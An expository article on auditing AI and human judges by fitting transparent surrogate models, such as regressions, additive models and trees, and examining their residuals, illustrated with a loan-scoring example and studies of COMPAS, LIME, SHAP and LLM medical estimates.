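# Auditing AI judgments with transparent surrogate models and their residuals

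## Splitting a judgment into an explained part and a residual

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that an analyst fits to the outputs of an opaque decision-maker to describe how it decides. The decision-maker, which psychologists call the judge, may be a neural network, a large language model or a human expert. The analyst needs a large set of its judgments and the facts of each case in numerical form, but does not need to look inside the judge. The analyst then uses regression to fit a formula that predicts the judgments from those facts. This splits each judgment into the formula's prediction and a residual, which is the difference between the judgment and the prediction. Psychologists have analysed clinicians in this way since the 1950s, and computer scientists have done something similar with neural networks since the late 1980s.

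Splitting a judgment this way appeals to auditors because nobody can read off how a large network reached its judgment, but most people can read a formula with four weights, and the residual can be measured. It doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone that the formula shows what the system does, or that the residual shows where the system goes wrong.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, where each score is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. An auditor wants to know what the scores depend on. She chooses four cues, which are readable input features that a judgment may depend on: yearly income in thousands of dollars, debt payments as a percentage of income, years in the current job, and missed payments in the past two years. Then she collects the system's scores for a few thousand applications.

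Probabilities are awkward to model as sums because they can't go below 0 or above 1. The auditor therefore converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.77 becomes 1.21, and 0.23 becomes −1.21. Adding one unit to the log-odds always multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by about 2.7.

Write J(x) for the judge's log-odds on case x. The auditor looks for the weights that make the squared misses, added up over all her cases, as small as possible. She gets this surrogate:

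s(x) = −0.2 + 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.10 × years − 0.60 × missed payments

Each weight gives the change in the prediction when its cue rises by one unit and the other cues stay the same. One missed payment lowers the prediction by 0.60, as much as an extra $15,000 of income raises it. Weights in different units can't be compared directly. The weight for income (0.04 per $1,000) is smaller than the weight for career length (0.10 per year), but incomes vary by far more thousands of dollars than careers do by years, so analysts often put all cues on a common scale first. If a judge returns only a yes or a no, the analyst can use logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a yes from the same kind of weighted sum. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) does this for the credit decisions of five language models. The loan surrogate is what *A Survey on the Explainability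 of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) calls global, because it approximates the judge over the whole range of cases. A local surrogate would approximate the judge around a single applicant.

The split itself is one line:

J(x) = s(x) + e(x)

The last term, e(x), is the residual, which equals the judge's output minus the surrogate's prediction for the same case. Five applications illustrate it.

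| Applicant | Income | Debt (%) | Years | Missed | Judge's probability | Judge's score J | Surrogate s | Residual e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 1.20 | +0.01 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.50 | +0.49 |
| C | 35 | 35 | 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.95 | +1.03 |
| D | 120 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.99 | 3.10 | −1.11 |
| E | 60 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.25 | −0.84 |

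For applicant A, the formula gives −0.2 + 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.20, almost exactly the judge's score. It misses the judge's score in the other four rows. The equation holds for all five rows by definition, and would also hold for a surrogate with random weights, though the residuals would be larger. By contrast, a claim about how small e is on new cases, or about what e consists of, could be false.

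### How close is close?

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the judge's outputs on cases not used to fit it. It is usually measured by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared differences between the judge's scores and their average. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting that average scores 0.

The restriction to new cases matters because a regression with enough weights will also fit chance patterns in its sample. To guard against this, the auditor can set some applications aside before fitting, or use cross-validation, in which she fits the formula several times, each time leaving out a different portion of the cases and scoring the formula only on that portion. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a regression that predicted the authorship of 300 short chat messages from readable cues.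 Its predictions correlated with the truth at 0.56 on the messages used to fit it, but at only 0.40 in cross-validation.

Suppose the loan surrogate reaches an R² of 0.90 on 500 applications that the auditor held back. The variance of the residuals is then about a tenth of the variance of the scores. R² averages over cases, so it can be high even when the surrogate misses some of them badly. On the five rows of the table, four of which were included because the surrogate misses them, R² is −0.47, which is worse than predicting the average score of those rows for each one. Both figures can be correct, but an auditor who reports only the first has not yet examined applicants C, D and E.

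In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model write surrogates for 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. On later patients, the surrogates matched the models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's 42-term regression. The average error in log-odds was 0.126 for the language model's surrogates and 0.186 for the analyst's. An error of 0.126 is about three percentage points when the predicted probability is near 50%.

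### A model of the judge is not a model of repayment

In the loan example, the surrogate predicts the judge's scores, so nothing so far depends on whether anyone repaid. If the regression used the same four cues to predict recorded repayments and defaults instead, it would be an ordinary predictive model of borrowers, and the auditor would learn nothing from it about the AI system.

A model of a system's scores and a model of outcomes are easy to confuse because they can look identical on paper, and it is often useful to have both. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted a "mimic model" to the scores of a risk-scoring system and an "outcome model" to what later happened. They used the same cases, cues and kind of readable model for both, so that the two could be compared. One system they studied was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores the risk that a defendant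 will reoffend. The mimic model assigned low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, whereas the outcome model assigned the highest risk to the young. An auditor with only the outcome model would have missed this feature of COMPAS. Tan and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because only 3 percent of the defendants in their data were between 18 and 20 years old and several things inside COMPAS might produce the gap.

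Psychologists made the same distinction much earlier. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, called a regression that predicts the outcome an actuarial model and a regression that predicts the judge's judgments a bootstrapping model (unrelated to statistical resampling). Researchers in this field routinely fit both and combine them in the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into a part from the cues and a part from the residuals.

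### What a residual can contain

Applicants B to E each have a sizeable residual, for four different reasons.

When the auditor resubmits B's application unchanged, the system returns 0.55 instead of 0.73. The residual goes from +0.49 to −0.30, and over twenty submissions it averages near zero. The part of a residual that changes when the same case is resubmitted is noise. No formula based on the cues could predict it, so improving the surrogate will not remove it. Language models commonly give different answers to the same input, which is why Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, collected ten answers for each of 20,000 simulated patients when they modelled estimates of heart risk. A conventional scoring program that always gives the same output for the same input has no noise, so its whole residual is systematic,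 meaning that it recurs every time the case is submitted.

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), the psychologist Paul Hoffman separated the noise in human judges' residuals from the repeatable variation that a surrogate failed to explain. Two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, then did it again several days later. The surrogate's predictions correlated at 0.829 with the judgments of one of them, Judge 18. That gives an R² of 0.69, which leaves nearly a third of the variation unexplained. But Judge 18's reliability, the agreement between the two rounds, was only 0.836. Correcting for this inconsistency raised the correlation to 0.907 and left 17.7 percent of the repeatable variation unexplained. The same correction left none unexplained for Judge 15, whose residual was therefore all noise, as far as the data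 could show, while Judge 18's was only partly noise.

Applicant C's residual stays close to +1.03 however often the auditor submits the application. In a free-text box, the form mentions a relative who will guarantee the loan. The AI system takes this into account, but the auditor's list of cues doesn't include it. A missing cue produces this kind of residual, and adding the guarantee as a fifth column in the data would let the surrogate model account for it.

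Applicant D has a high income, and the surrogate adds the same amount to its prediction for every dollar of it. The judge's scores stop rising with income at around $90,000. If the auditor caps income at that figure and leaves the other weights alone, the prediction for D falls from 3.10 to 1.90 and the residual shrinks to +0.09. The original residual therefore came from the shape of the formula rather than from a missing cue. A weighted sum misses curves like this one, and it also misses interactions, where the effect of one cue depends on another. For example, a missed payment might count for much more when debts are high than when they are low.

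One way to tell C's problem from D's is to try more flexible surrogates on the same cues and see whether the residuals shrink. Tan and colleagues did this for COMPAS and for the scores of the online lender Lending Club, measuring the typical size of a residual (the root-mean-square error). For Lending Club, on a scale from 2 to 36, a plain weighted sum had an error of 3.27. Letting each cue follow a curve reduced it to 2.60, and adding interactions reduced it to 2.52. Much of the weighted sum's avoidable error therefore came from fitting straight lines to curved relationships. For COMPAS, on a scale from 1 to 10, the same three surrogates had errors of 2.11, 2.01 and 2.00, and a random forest, a very flexible model that nobody can read, had an error of 2.02. Extra flexibility barely helped, and neither did 3,000 more cases, which reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues concluded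 that their data probably lacked cues that COMPAS uses. That seems the best reading of the numbers, though they don't show which cues are missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that a class of surrogates is inadequate, or misspecified, if even the best surrogate in it leaves a large error.

A more complicated account of a judge isn't necessarily more faithful, either. One psychologist in Hoffman's data said he considered test scores in pairs and gave extreme values more weight than middling ones. Hoffman built a surrogate from that description, and it correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. This is only one judge, and Hoffman does not rely on the result heavily.

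The remaining case is applicant E, whose residual of −0.84 recurs and is not explained by a guarantor or unusual income. When the auditor changes only the postcode on the form, the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.78, very close to what the surrogate predicts. The score therefore depends on the postcode, which the judge should ignore. Statistically, this is the same situation as C's guarantor, because the judge is responding to a feature that is not on the list. The auditor needs a rule about fair lending, which no regression contains, to classify using the postcode as a fault and considering the guarantor as good sense.

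A fault of this kind can therefore appear in the explained part instead of the residual. If the auditor had listed the postcode as a fifth cue, its effect would have been visible among the weights. Han and colleagues found a similar dependence by testing for it. They asked three language models to estimate kidney function from age, sex, a blood test and race, then fitted a formula to the estimates. The formula had the same form as a medical equation that adjusted for race until specialists removed that adjustment. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3 percent higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same other values. The difference was 22.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, larger than the adjustment in the original equation, and 0.8 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

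Leaving a sensitive cue off the list can make the residual understate that cue's influence. Postcodes correlate with incomes, so a regression without postcodes will attribute some of their effect to income, and that part will be missing from the residual. Tan and colleagues make a similar argument about race, which correlates with so many other features that deleting it from a model's inputs does not remove the bias. They deliberately include protected attributes in their mimic models.

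### Two origins and two aims

The psychologist Egon Brunswik held that people always infer the things they care about from cues that are only probably right, as one infers ripeness from the colour of a banana, rather than perceiving them directly. His lens model places these cues between the judge and the thing judged. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) presents the model with both the judgment and the truth as functions of the same cues, so that a judge does well to the extent that the two functions match. Hoffman credited Brunswik and his follower Kenneth Hammond with suggesting that multiple regression could describe judgment, and his 1960 paper turned the idea into a research method. Estimating a judge's cue weights from many judgments later became known as policy capturing.

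The idea came up again in machine learning, where the judge was a neural network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the work to a routine that Stephen Gallant published in 1988 for extracting if-then rules from a simple neural network. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described TREPAN, an algorithm that treats a trained network as a black box, queries it on as many artificial cases as it needs, and grows a decision tree that imitates the answers. They measured the tree's accuracy, the percentage of test cases it classified correctly, and its fidelity, the percentage on which it agreed with the network. On heart-disease data the network was right 84.5 percent of the time and the tree 81.8 percent, and the two agreed on 94.1 percent of patients. A tree grown directly from the patients' records was right 71.0 percent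 of the time.

The tree could be meant to replace the network or to explain it. Zhou pointed out that the field had been pursuing both goals at once and that they conflict. When the network gets a case wrong, extracted rules lose accuracy if they copy the mistake and fidelity if they correct it. Someone who wants a readable replacement should care about accuracy and ignore fidelity, and someone who wants to understand the network should do the reverse. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, goes further, arguing that for an auditor, a surrogate that outperforms the system is an "actively bad result" because it may hide the system's limitations.

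For example, suppose that people like Applicant E repay 78 percent of the time, as the surrogate predicts. An engineer who plans to retire the AI system can treat the residual of −0.84 as an error that the simpler model has removed. Psychologists such as Goldberg (1970) hoped for this kind of improvement. In *Man versus Model of Man*, he asked when a model of a clinician predicts better than the clinician does. But if the bank keeps the AI system, E will still get the lower score, and the residual is what the auditor most needs to see.

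Which aim makes sense depends partly on how much worse the replacement would predict. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for a model that is readable from the start. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with a readable model on its own data, using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box scored 0.917, and the readable model, trained directly on outcomes, scored 0.900. Many banks would probably accept that loss for a formula they can print. Where the gap is wider, or where the task requires reading whole documents and a short list of cues isn't enough, the opaque system is likely to stay in use, with the surrogate beside it as what Bewley calls a "scientific instrument". Bewley adds that anyone using a surrogate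 this way should display its uncertainties rather than smooth them away.

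## Fitting the surrogate: cases, cues, model class and fidelity

In the loan example, the auditor already had a few thousand applications, four cues and a weighted sum. An auditor starting from nothing has to choose all of these, and each choice changes what ends up in the residual.

### Choosing the cases

The auditor can draw applications at random from those the bank received, or she can make them up. Brunswik argued for sampling from real life, which he called representative design. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student around for four weeks and stopped her at random moments to ask how big the object in front of her was. The 180 situations combined sizes and distances as she normally met them.

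The usual alternative is a factorial design. The auditor picks a few levels of each cue, such as incomes of $30,000, $60,000 and $120,000, and builds one application for every combination. Four cues at three levels make 81 applications. Every level of one cue appears equally often with every level of the others, so the cues don't correlate and the regression can separate their weights. Real incomes and debts are correlated, which makes their separate weights harder to estimate. The design also covers combinations that a random sample might barely contain, such as high earners with several missed payments.

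The drawback is that some of the applications will be absurd. If age is one of the cues, the grid may include 20-year-olds who have spent fifteen years in their current job. These cases affect the weights as much as ordinary ones, and fidelity on the grid is a poor guide to fidelity on the bank's actual customers.

Even Brunswik's followers often used factorial grids. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies, 74 of them by his followers. Of those 74, 42 used invented cases, and 33 of these combined the cues factorially, all without removing the unrealistic combinations.

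It is less clear how much this matters. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies captured from realistic and unrealistic cases, and six of them reported differences. In one study, three cues had a significant effect on the bail that San Diego judges set in invented cases, but only one did in 105 real hearings. In another, livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 cues when they rated 64 pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they rated pigs in photographs. But there were only eight photographs, and a regression on eight cases has almost no power to detect eleven cues, so that result may be weak evidence about the experts.

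Better evidence comes from research on overconfidence, which Dhami and colleagues also review. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) asked people general-knowledge questions and how confident they were in each answer. On a selected set of questions, people were right 52.9 percent of the time and their average confidence was 66.7 percent. On questions about randomly sampled German cities, the figures were 71.7 and 70.8 percent. The apparent overconfidence came largely from how the questions were chosen. An auditor who tests an AI system only on tricky applications could similarly mistake an effect of case selection for a fault in the system.

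Auditors of AI systems often don't have to choose between the two designs. The typical study in the review showed each person about 50 cases, but a scoring system can process thousands overnight. The auditor can fit and score her surrogate on a random sample of real applications, then add constructed ones where the sample has few cases. Brunswik once made a similar compromise when he built schematic faces from a factorial grid and left out the unrealistic ones.

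### Choosing the cues

Psychologists usually find candidate cues by interviewing people who do the job, reading past files or running a pilot study. For a 1987 study of how engineers judge highway safety, Hammond and colleagues used ten cues that safety experts considered essential. They got eight from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes of each road.

The standard advice to keep the list of cues as short as possible suited studies with 50 cases, because weights become unstable when there are few cases per cue. With thousands of cases, the auditor can use a longer list, and the limit is more likely to be how many cues a reader is willing to consider. Cues should also stay in their original units where possible, because an auditor who records an applicant's age as "young" instead of 24 has already done part of the judging.

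Some cues exist only in prose. Applicant C's guarantor appears in a free-text box, so someone has to read every form and enter a 1 if it mentions a guarantor and a 0 if it doesn't. Researchers have long done this kind of coding by hand, and a language model can now do it for thousands of forms at little cost. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) presents an algorithm that also proposes the cues themselves, as concepts that a reader can verify.

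Coding errors distort both the surrogate's predictions and the residuals. If the coder overlooks a fifth of the guarantors, the surrogate will have the wrong cue value for those applicants, and their residuals will make it look as though the judge used a cue that isn't on the list. The auditor can estimate the error rate by coding a few hundred forms herself. She should also hide the judge's scores from the coder, and preferably use a different language model for coding from the one she is auditing. Suppose the judge misreads "my uncle refused to guarantee the loan" as a guarantee. If the same model codes the forms, it will probably enter a 1, the surrogate will predict the high score correctly, and the misreading will not show up in the residual.

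### Querying the judge

The judge should answer in the form it uses in practice. Dhami and colleagues criticise a study that asked doctors to rate how likely they were to prescribe a drug, when doctors actually either prescribe it or don't. A rating is convenient for regression, but it may not reflect the same judgment. The same applies when an auditor asks for a score out of 100 from a language model that normally approves or rejects loans.

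The auditor submits each case more than once, using a fresh session each time so that earlier cases can't influence later ones. The noise variance can be estimated from two submissions per case, as half the average squared difference between the two scores. Suppose the scores have a variance of 1.00 across applications and the noise has a variance of 0.06. A surrogate with an R² of 0.90 then leaves a residual variance of 0.10, of which 0.06 is noise and 0.04 is systematic. No surrogate could exceed an R² of 0.94 on single submissions, whatever cues it used. If the auditor averages ten submissions of each application, the noise variance falls to 0.006 and most of the residual is systematic.

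Repeats use up queries that could have gone to new cases, and how many cases the auditor needs depends on her question. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a small language model needed around 500 queries to learn to imitate a classifier of abusive language, and roughly 500 to 750 before its estimate of the difference in AUC between groups matched the classifier's. A regression with four weights would need fewer cases than a neural network, but an auditor comparing groups still needs enough cases from each group.

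### One formula for all cases, or one for each

A global surrogate is the readable model g that minimises

(1/n) Σ (J(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² + λ × size(g)

The sum runs over all n cases in the sample. The size of g might be the number of cues with nonzero weights or the number of branches in a tree, and λ sets how much fidelity the auditor will give up for a smaller g. When λ is zero and g is a weighted sum, fitting g is the ordinary regression from the loan example.

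The best-known way to fit a local surrogate around a single case, x₀, is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. As Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe it, LIME draws artificial cases z from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the data, gets the judge's output for each, and fits a weighted sum that minimises

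Σ w(zⱼ) (J(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))² + λ × size(g)

The only new element is the weight w(z), which shrinks as z gets further from x₀. A common choice is exp(−d² / σ²), where d is the distance from z to x₀ and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The user reads the coefficients as the reasons for that one judgment.

Applicant D shows why such a formula can't support a claim about the whole policy. D earns $120,000, and the system's scores stop rising with income at around $90,000, so a good surrogate fitted closely around D would give income a weight of zero. That is correct near D, but an auditor who concluded that the system ignores income would be wrong about most applicants. Distant cases count for almost nothing in the weighted sum of squares, so even a perfect local fit is no evidence about them.

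LIME's formulas don't always describe the neighbourhood well, either. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of cues, or 1.5 for four cues. If the cues are measured in standard deviations, a case one standard deviation away still gets 64 percent of the full weight under the formula above. Laugel and colleagues applied LIME to three points in different parts of a two-dimensional dataset and got boundaries with similar slopes, although the classifier's boundary ran in different directions near each point. On a credit dataset, they raised average local fidelity from 0.67 with standard LIME to 0.85 by sampling around the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood raised it only to 0.70.

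SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also explains one case at a time. It treats the cues as players in a game and applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among them (Moreira, Sindhgatta and colleagues, *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics*, 2020). Suppose the score is 1.0 with no information about the particular applicant. Adding his high debts alone would lower it to 0.8, adding his missed payment alone would lower it to 0.6, and adding both lowers it to −0.6. If the debts are added first, they account for −0.2 and the missed payment for −1.4. If the missed payment is added first, it accounts for −0.4 and the debts for −1.2. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving −0.7 to the debts and −0.9 to the missed payment.

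These two numbers add up to the whole drop of 1.6. That is convenient for explaining a decision to the applicant, but it means that exact SHAP values never leave the auditor a residual to investigate for the case they explain. If the two cues interact in a way that a weighted sum would miss, SHAP splits the effect of that interaction between them.

Fitting a global surrogate directly to a model's outputs can give a much more accurate account than averaging many local explanations. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods. For a neural network that predicted loan scores, curves assembled from SHAP values had a typical error of 4.83, against about 1.7 for curves fitted to the network's outputs. On a bicycle-rental dataset the gap was small, 0.96 against 0.92. Averaging is therefore sometimes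 harmless, but the auditor can't know whether it is without scoring the averaged account as a global surrogate.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that global surrogates, by contrast, can smooth away distinct regimes, and recommends flagging the regions where the global formula is unreliable. *ExplainReduce* (2025) takes a middle course, replacing a large collection of local models with a small representative set. An auditor who wants to make claims about a policy should probably start with a global surrogate and use local ones to examine the cases it misses.

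### Which kind of readable model

The auditor must also decide what sort of formula g may be. The main options leave different things in the residual.

| Model | What there is to read | What it captures well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One weight per cue | Straight-line effects that add up | Curves and interactions |
| Generalised additive model | One curve per cue | Effects of any shape that add up | Interactions |
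| Additive model with pairs | The curves, plus a grid for each chosen pair of cues | Interactions between two cues | Interactions among three or more |
| Decision tree | A path of yes-or-no questions to each prediction | Thresholds and interactions | Gradual slopes |
| Rule list | If-then rules, applied in order | A few clear exceptions | Gradual slopes |

*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) puts linear models, trees and rule sets on a common scale by counting their coefficients, splits and conditions, respectively. This treats a coefficient and a split as equally easy to read, which is debatable, but it shows how much worse a surrogate can be when its model class suits the judge poorly.

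Suppose a judge scores people by adding up four independent cues that matter equally and are spread evenly over their ranges. A linear model reproduces the judge's scores exactly with four weights. A tree gives everyone in the same leaf (the end of a path) the same prediction, so it approximates each slope with steps. With m leaves, its R² can't exceed 1 − 1/√m, so it needs at least 100 leaves, or 99 splits, to reach 0.90. If the judge instead rejects anyone with debts above 40 percent and more than two missed payments, a tree needs only two splits, while a linear model can't reproduce the rule.

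Rule lists suit the same kind of judge as trees do. To find the prediction for an applicant, the reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. This is easy for one applicant, but the tenth rule applies only to people whom the first nine don't cover, so a long list is hard to understand as a policy.

TREPAN, a tree-growing algorithm from the 1990s, addressed the problem with slopes by using composite questions, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold. Such a question counts how many conditions are met, which brings the tree closer to a weighted sum. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions, and on four datasets the trees' predictions matched the networks' on between 85.7 and 95.9 percent of test cases. For recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions, while a standard algorithm trained directly on the data produced a tree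 with 155.

TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question in its tree, generating new ones when the training data ran short. It drew each feature separately from that feature's distribution, so the generated cases lacked most correlations between features and were open to Brunswik's objection. To decide which branch to expand next, it multiplied the share of cases reaching each branch by the tree's error rate on those cases. A branch with 30 percent of cases and an error rate of 20 percent scores 0.06, while one with 5 percent of cases and an error rate of 50 percent scores 0.025. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but the tree may not describe a small group accurately until late in its growth, or at all if it reaches its size limit first.

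For tables of numbers, a generalised additive model is often the best compromise. It replaces each weight with a curve, so income can matter up to $90,000 and not beyond. One version, the explainable boosting machine, builds the curves from very small decision trees. The algorithm takes each cue in turn, fits a small tree on that cue to the model's remaining error, and adds a fraction of the tree's prediction to the model. After many rounds, the trees for income add up to a single curve. The algorithm can then add terms for a few pairs of cues that interact.

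Such curves can recover features of a judge. In their study of neural networks, Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict deaths from pneumonia after sorting measurements such as breathing rate into bins. They fitted an additive surrogate to the network's outputs using the unbinned measurements, and its curves had steps at the edges of the bins. They also point out that when a judge uses an interaction that the surrogate lacks, only part of the interaction appears in the residual. For example, if missed payments count for more when debts are high, the curve for missed payments will show an average effect, and the residual will contain only the departures from that average.

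The choice of surrogate model matters more for some judges than for others. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan and colleagues fitted surrogates to a Chicago police score that runs from 0 to 500. The typical error was 17.4 for a linear model, 17.2 for an additive model, 16.5 for an additive model with pairs of cues, and 14.0 for an unreadable random forest. Allowing curved effects for individual cues hardly reduced the error, and the forest evidently picked up combinations of cues that none of the readable models could express.

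### Scoring fidelity

Because R² averages over the held-out cases, the auditor should also calculate it separately for each group she plans to make claims about. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes a similar practice for yes-or-no judges, which is to calculate fidelity for each class when one is rare. If 95 percent of applicants are approved, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the judge 95 percent of the time but misses every rejection.

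High fidelity on a sample also doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will match the judge on other cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of cases from exact equivalence, where surrogate and judge agree on every possible input in some domain. An exactly equivalent surrogate leaves no residual, but it must be as complex as the judge's behaviour in that domain. The same survey describes hybrid systems, in which a readable model handles the cases it can and passes the rest to a black box. An audit with a surrogate instead splits the judge's score on each case into the surrogate's prediction and a residual.

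High fidelity also does not mean that the surrogate captures what makes the judge accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that some with high fidelity still lacked the networks' advantage over simpler models. Several predicted outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A network's advantage over a weighted sum may lie in the last few percent of the variance in its outputs, which a surrogate with an R² of 0.95 can miss.

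There is no agreed threshold for adequate fidelity, and recent projects use global surrogates in different ways. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) treats an explanation as meaningful only if the surrogate has high fidelity. Its surrogate is LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees, so it seems hard to call interpretable. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and finds that similar predictions don't imply that the models rely on the same inputs. The word "surrogate" can also mislead, because engineers use it for a fast emulator of a slow simulation, which may be as opaque as the original, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

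*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that describe large neural networks built for tables of data, sets the strictest standard among these recent papers. Among other requirements, a rule's outputs must correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, and its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's. The rule must also keep matching the network after the researchers disrupt the parts of the network that the rule doesn't mention. This test excludes rules that match the outputs by coincidence, but only someone with access to the network's internals can apply it.

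### Comparing the judge with the outcomes

An auditor may have no access to the model, even to submit queries. *Distill-and-Compare* addresses this situation. Tan and colleagues had COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request. They also had some facts about each defendant and a record of who went on to reoffend, but they couldn't use COMPAS to score anyone new.

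Their mimic model of the scores and their outcome model are both additive, so the researchers can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and see where the system assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. Two decision trees can't be compared this way, because they may use different splits in a different order.

The subtraction only makes sense if both models use the same scale. Actual risk barely changed below 350 on the Chicago police score, then rose steeply. Before subtracting, the researchers rescaled that score and Lending Club's so that equal steps in the score corresponded to equal steps in the log-odds of the outcome. They also put 95 percent confidence intervals around the differences. Each interval applies to a single point on a curve, so an auditor who scans many points should expect a few false alarms.

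Two systems with known ingredients served as checks. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and zero for everything else. The other was the Chicago score, for which the Chicago police had released 16 features and said that the score used only eight. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which include race and sex, although they were informative in the outcome model.

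For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models had very similar effects for previous offences and for age between 20 and 70. But the mimic model assigned more risk to African American defendants and to women, and less to white defendants and to men, than the outcomes suggested was warranted. Only 19 percent of the defendants were women, so the result for sex is based on a smaller group. Tan and colleagues caution that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination, which would make the outcome model a flawed standard.

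In the Lending Club data, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model of the lender's scores showed the same pattern, but it was much weaker. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have updated its scoring cautiously and with a delay. That is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out other explanations.

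The paper also includes a test for cues that the system used and the auditor lacks. Suppose that guarantors affect both the bank's scores and actual repayment, and that the auditor has no record of them. Her mimic model will then mispredict the scores of applicants with guarantors, and her outcome model will mispredict their repayments, so the two models' errors should correlate. For COMPAS, the 95 percent interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, while for the other three systems it lay between 0.00 and 0.03. A flaw shared by the two models, such as a missing interaction, could also produce a correlation, but this is less likely for COMPAS because even a random forest had fitted no better.

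The test can only detect a missing cue that also predicts the outcome. If the system relies on Applicant E's postcode but postcode has no bearing on repayment, omitting it will cause errors in the mimic model but not in the outcome model, and the correlation between the two models' errors will stay near zero. An auditor can therefore find no problem even though the system penalises people for something irrelevant. To detect this, she needs the postcode itself, or permission to change it and resubmit the form.

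## Why a surrogate can predict well and describe badly

A formula can predict a judge's outputs closely without resembling the process that produces them. Suppose the auditor has a full list of cues, thousands of applications, permission to resubmit them, and a surrogate with an R² of 0.95 on cases she held back. According to the main objection to surrogate models, even these results don't entitle her to report that the system weighs income, debt, years in the job and missed payments the way her formula does.

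### What "paramorphic" means

Hoffman raised this objection himself in his 1960 paper, using an analogy from mineralogy. A chemist who analyses a crystal may report that it is calcium carbonate. A mineralogist who measures its optical properties can tell whether it is calcite or aragonite, which have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite, so Hoffman called a regression model of a judge a "paramorphic representation". Like the chemical formula, the model is accurate and useful for prediction but incomplete, because it doesn't identify the underlying structure.

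Hoffman compared two formulas that look like different ways of thinking. One adds two cues, X + Y, and the other computes √(X² + Y² + 2XY). The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so for positive cues the formulas always give the same answer, and no collection of judgments could favour either one. Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had discovered the mental process. This didn't worry him, because by "mental process" he meant only the relationship between the information a judge receives and the resulting judgments.

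An auditor can often take the same attitude. If two formulas agree on every possible application, no applicant is affected by which one the system uses. A formula that agrees with the system on the applications she sampled but disagrees on others is much more dangerous, and there are several reasons to expect such formulas to be common.

### Weighted sums fit almost anything

By the mid-1970s, psychologists had fitted linear models to the judgments of loan officers, auditors, literary critics and trout hatchery employees, and to the votes of US senators. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1977) and reported that linear equations accounted for most of the predictable variance in these judgments. Thirty years later, Karelaia and Hogarth found that the correlation between people's judgments and the predictions of linear models fitted to them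 averaged 0.80 over 259 tasks.

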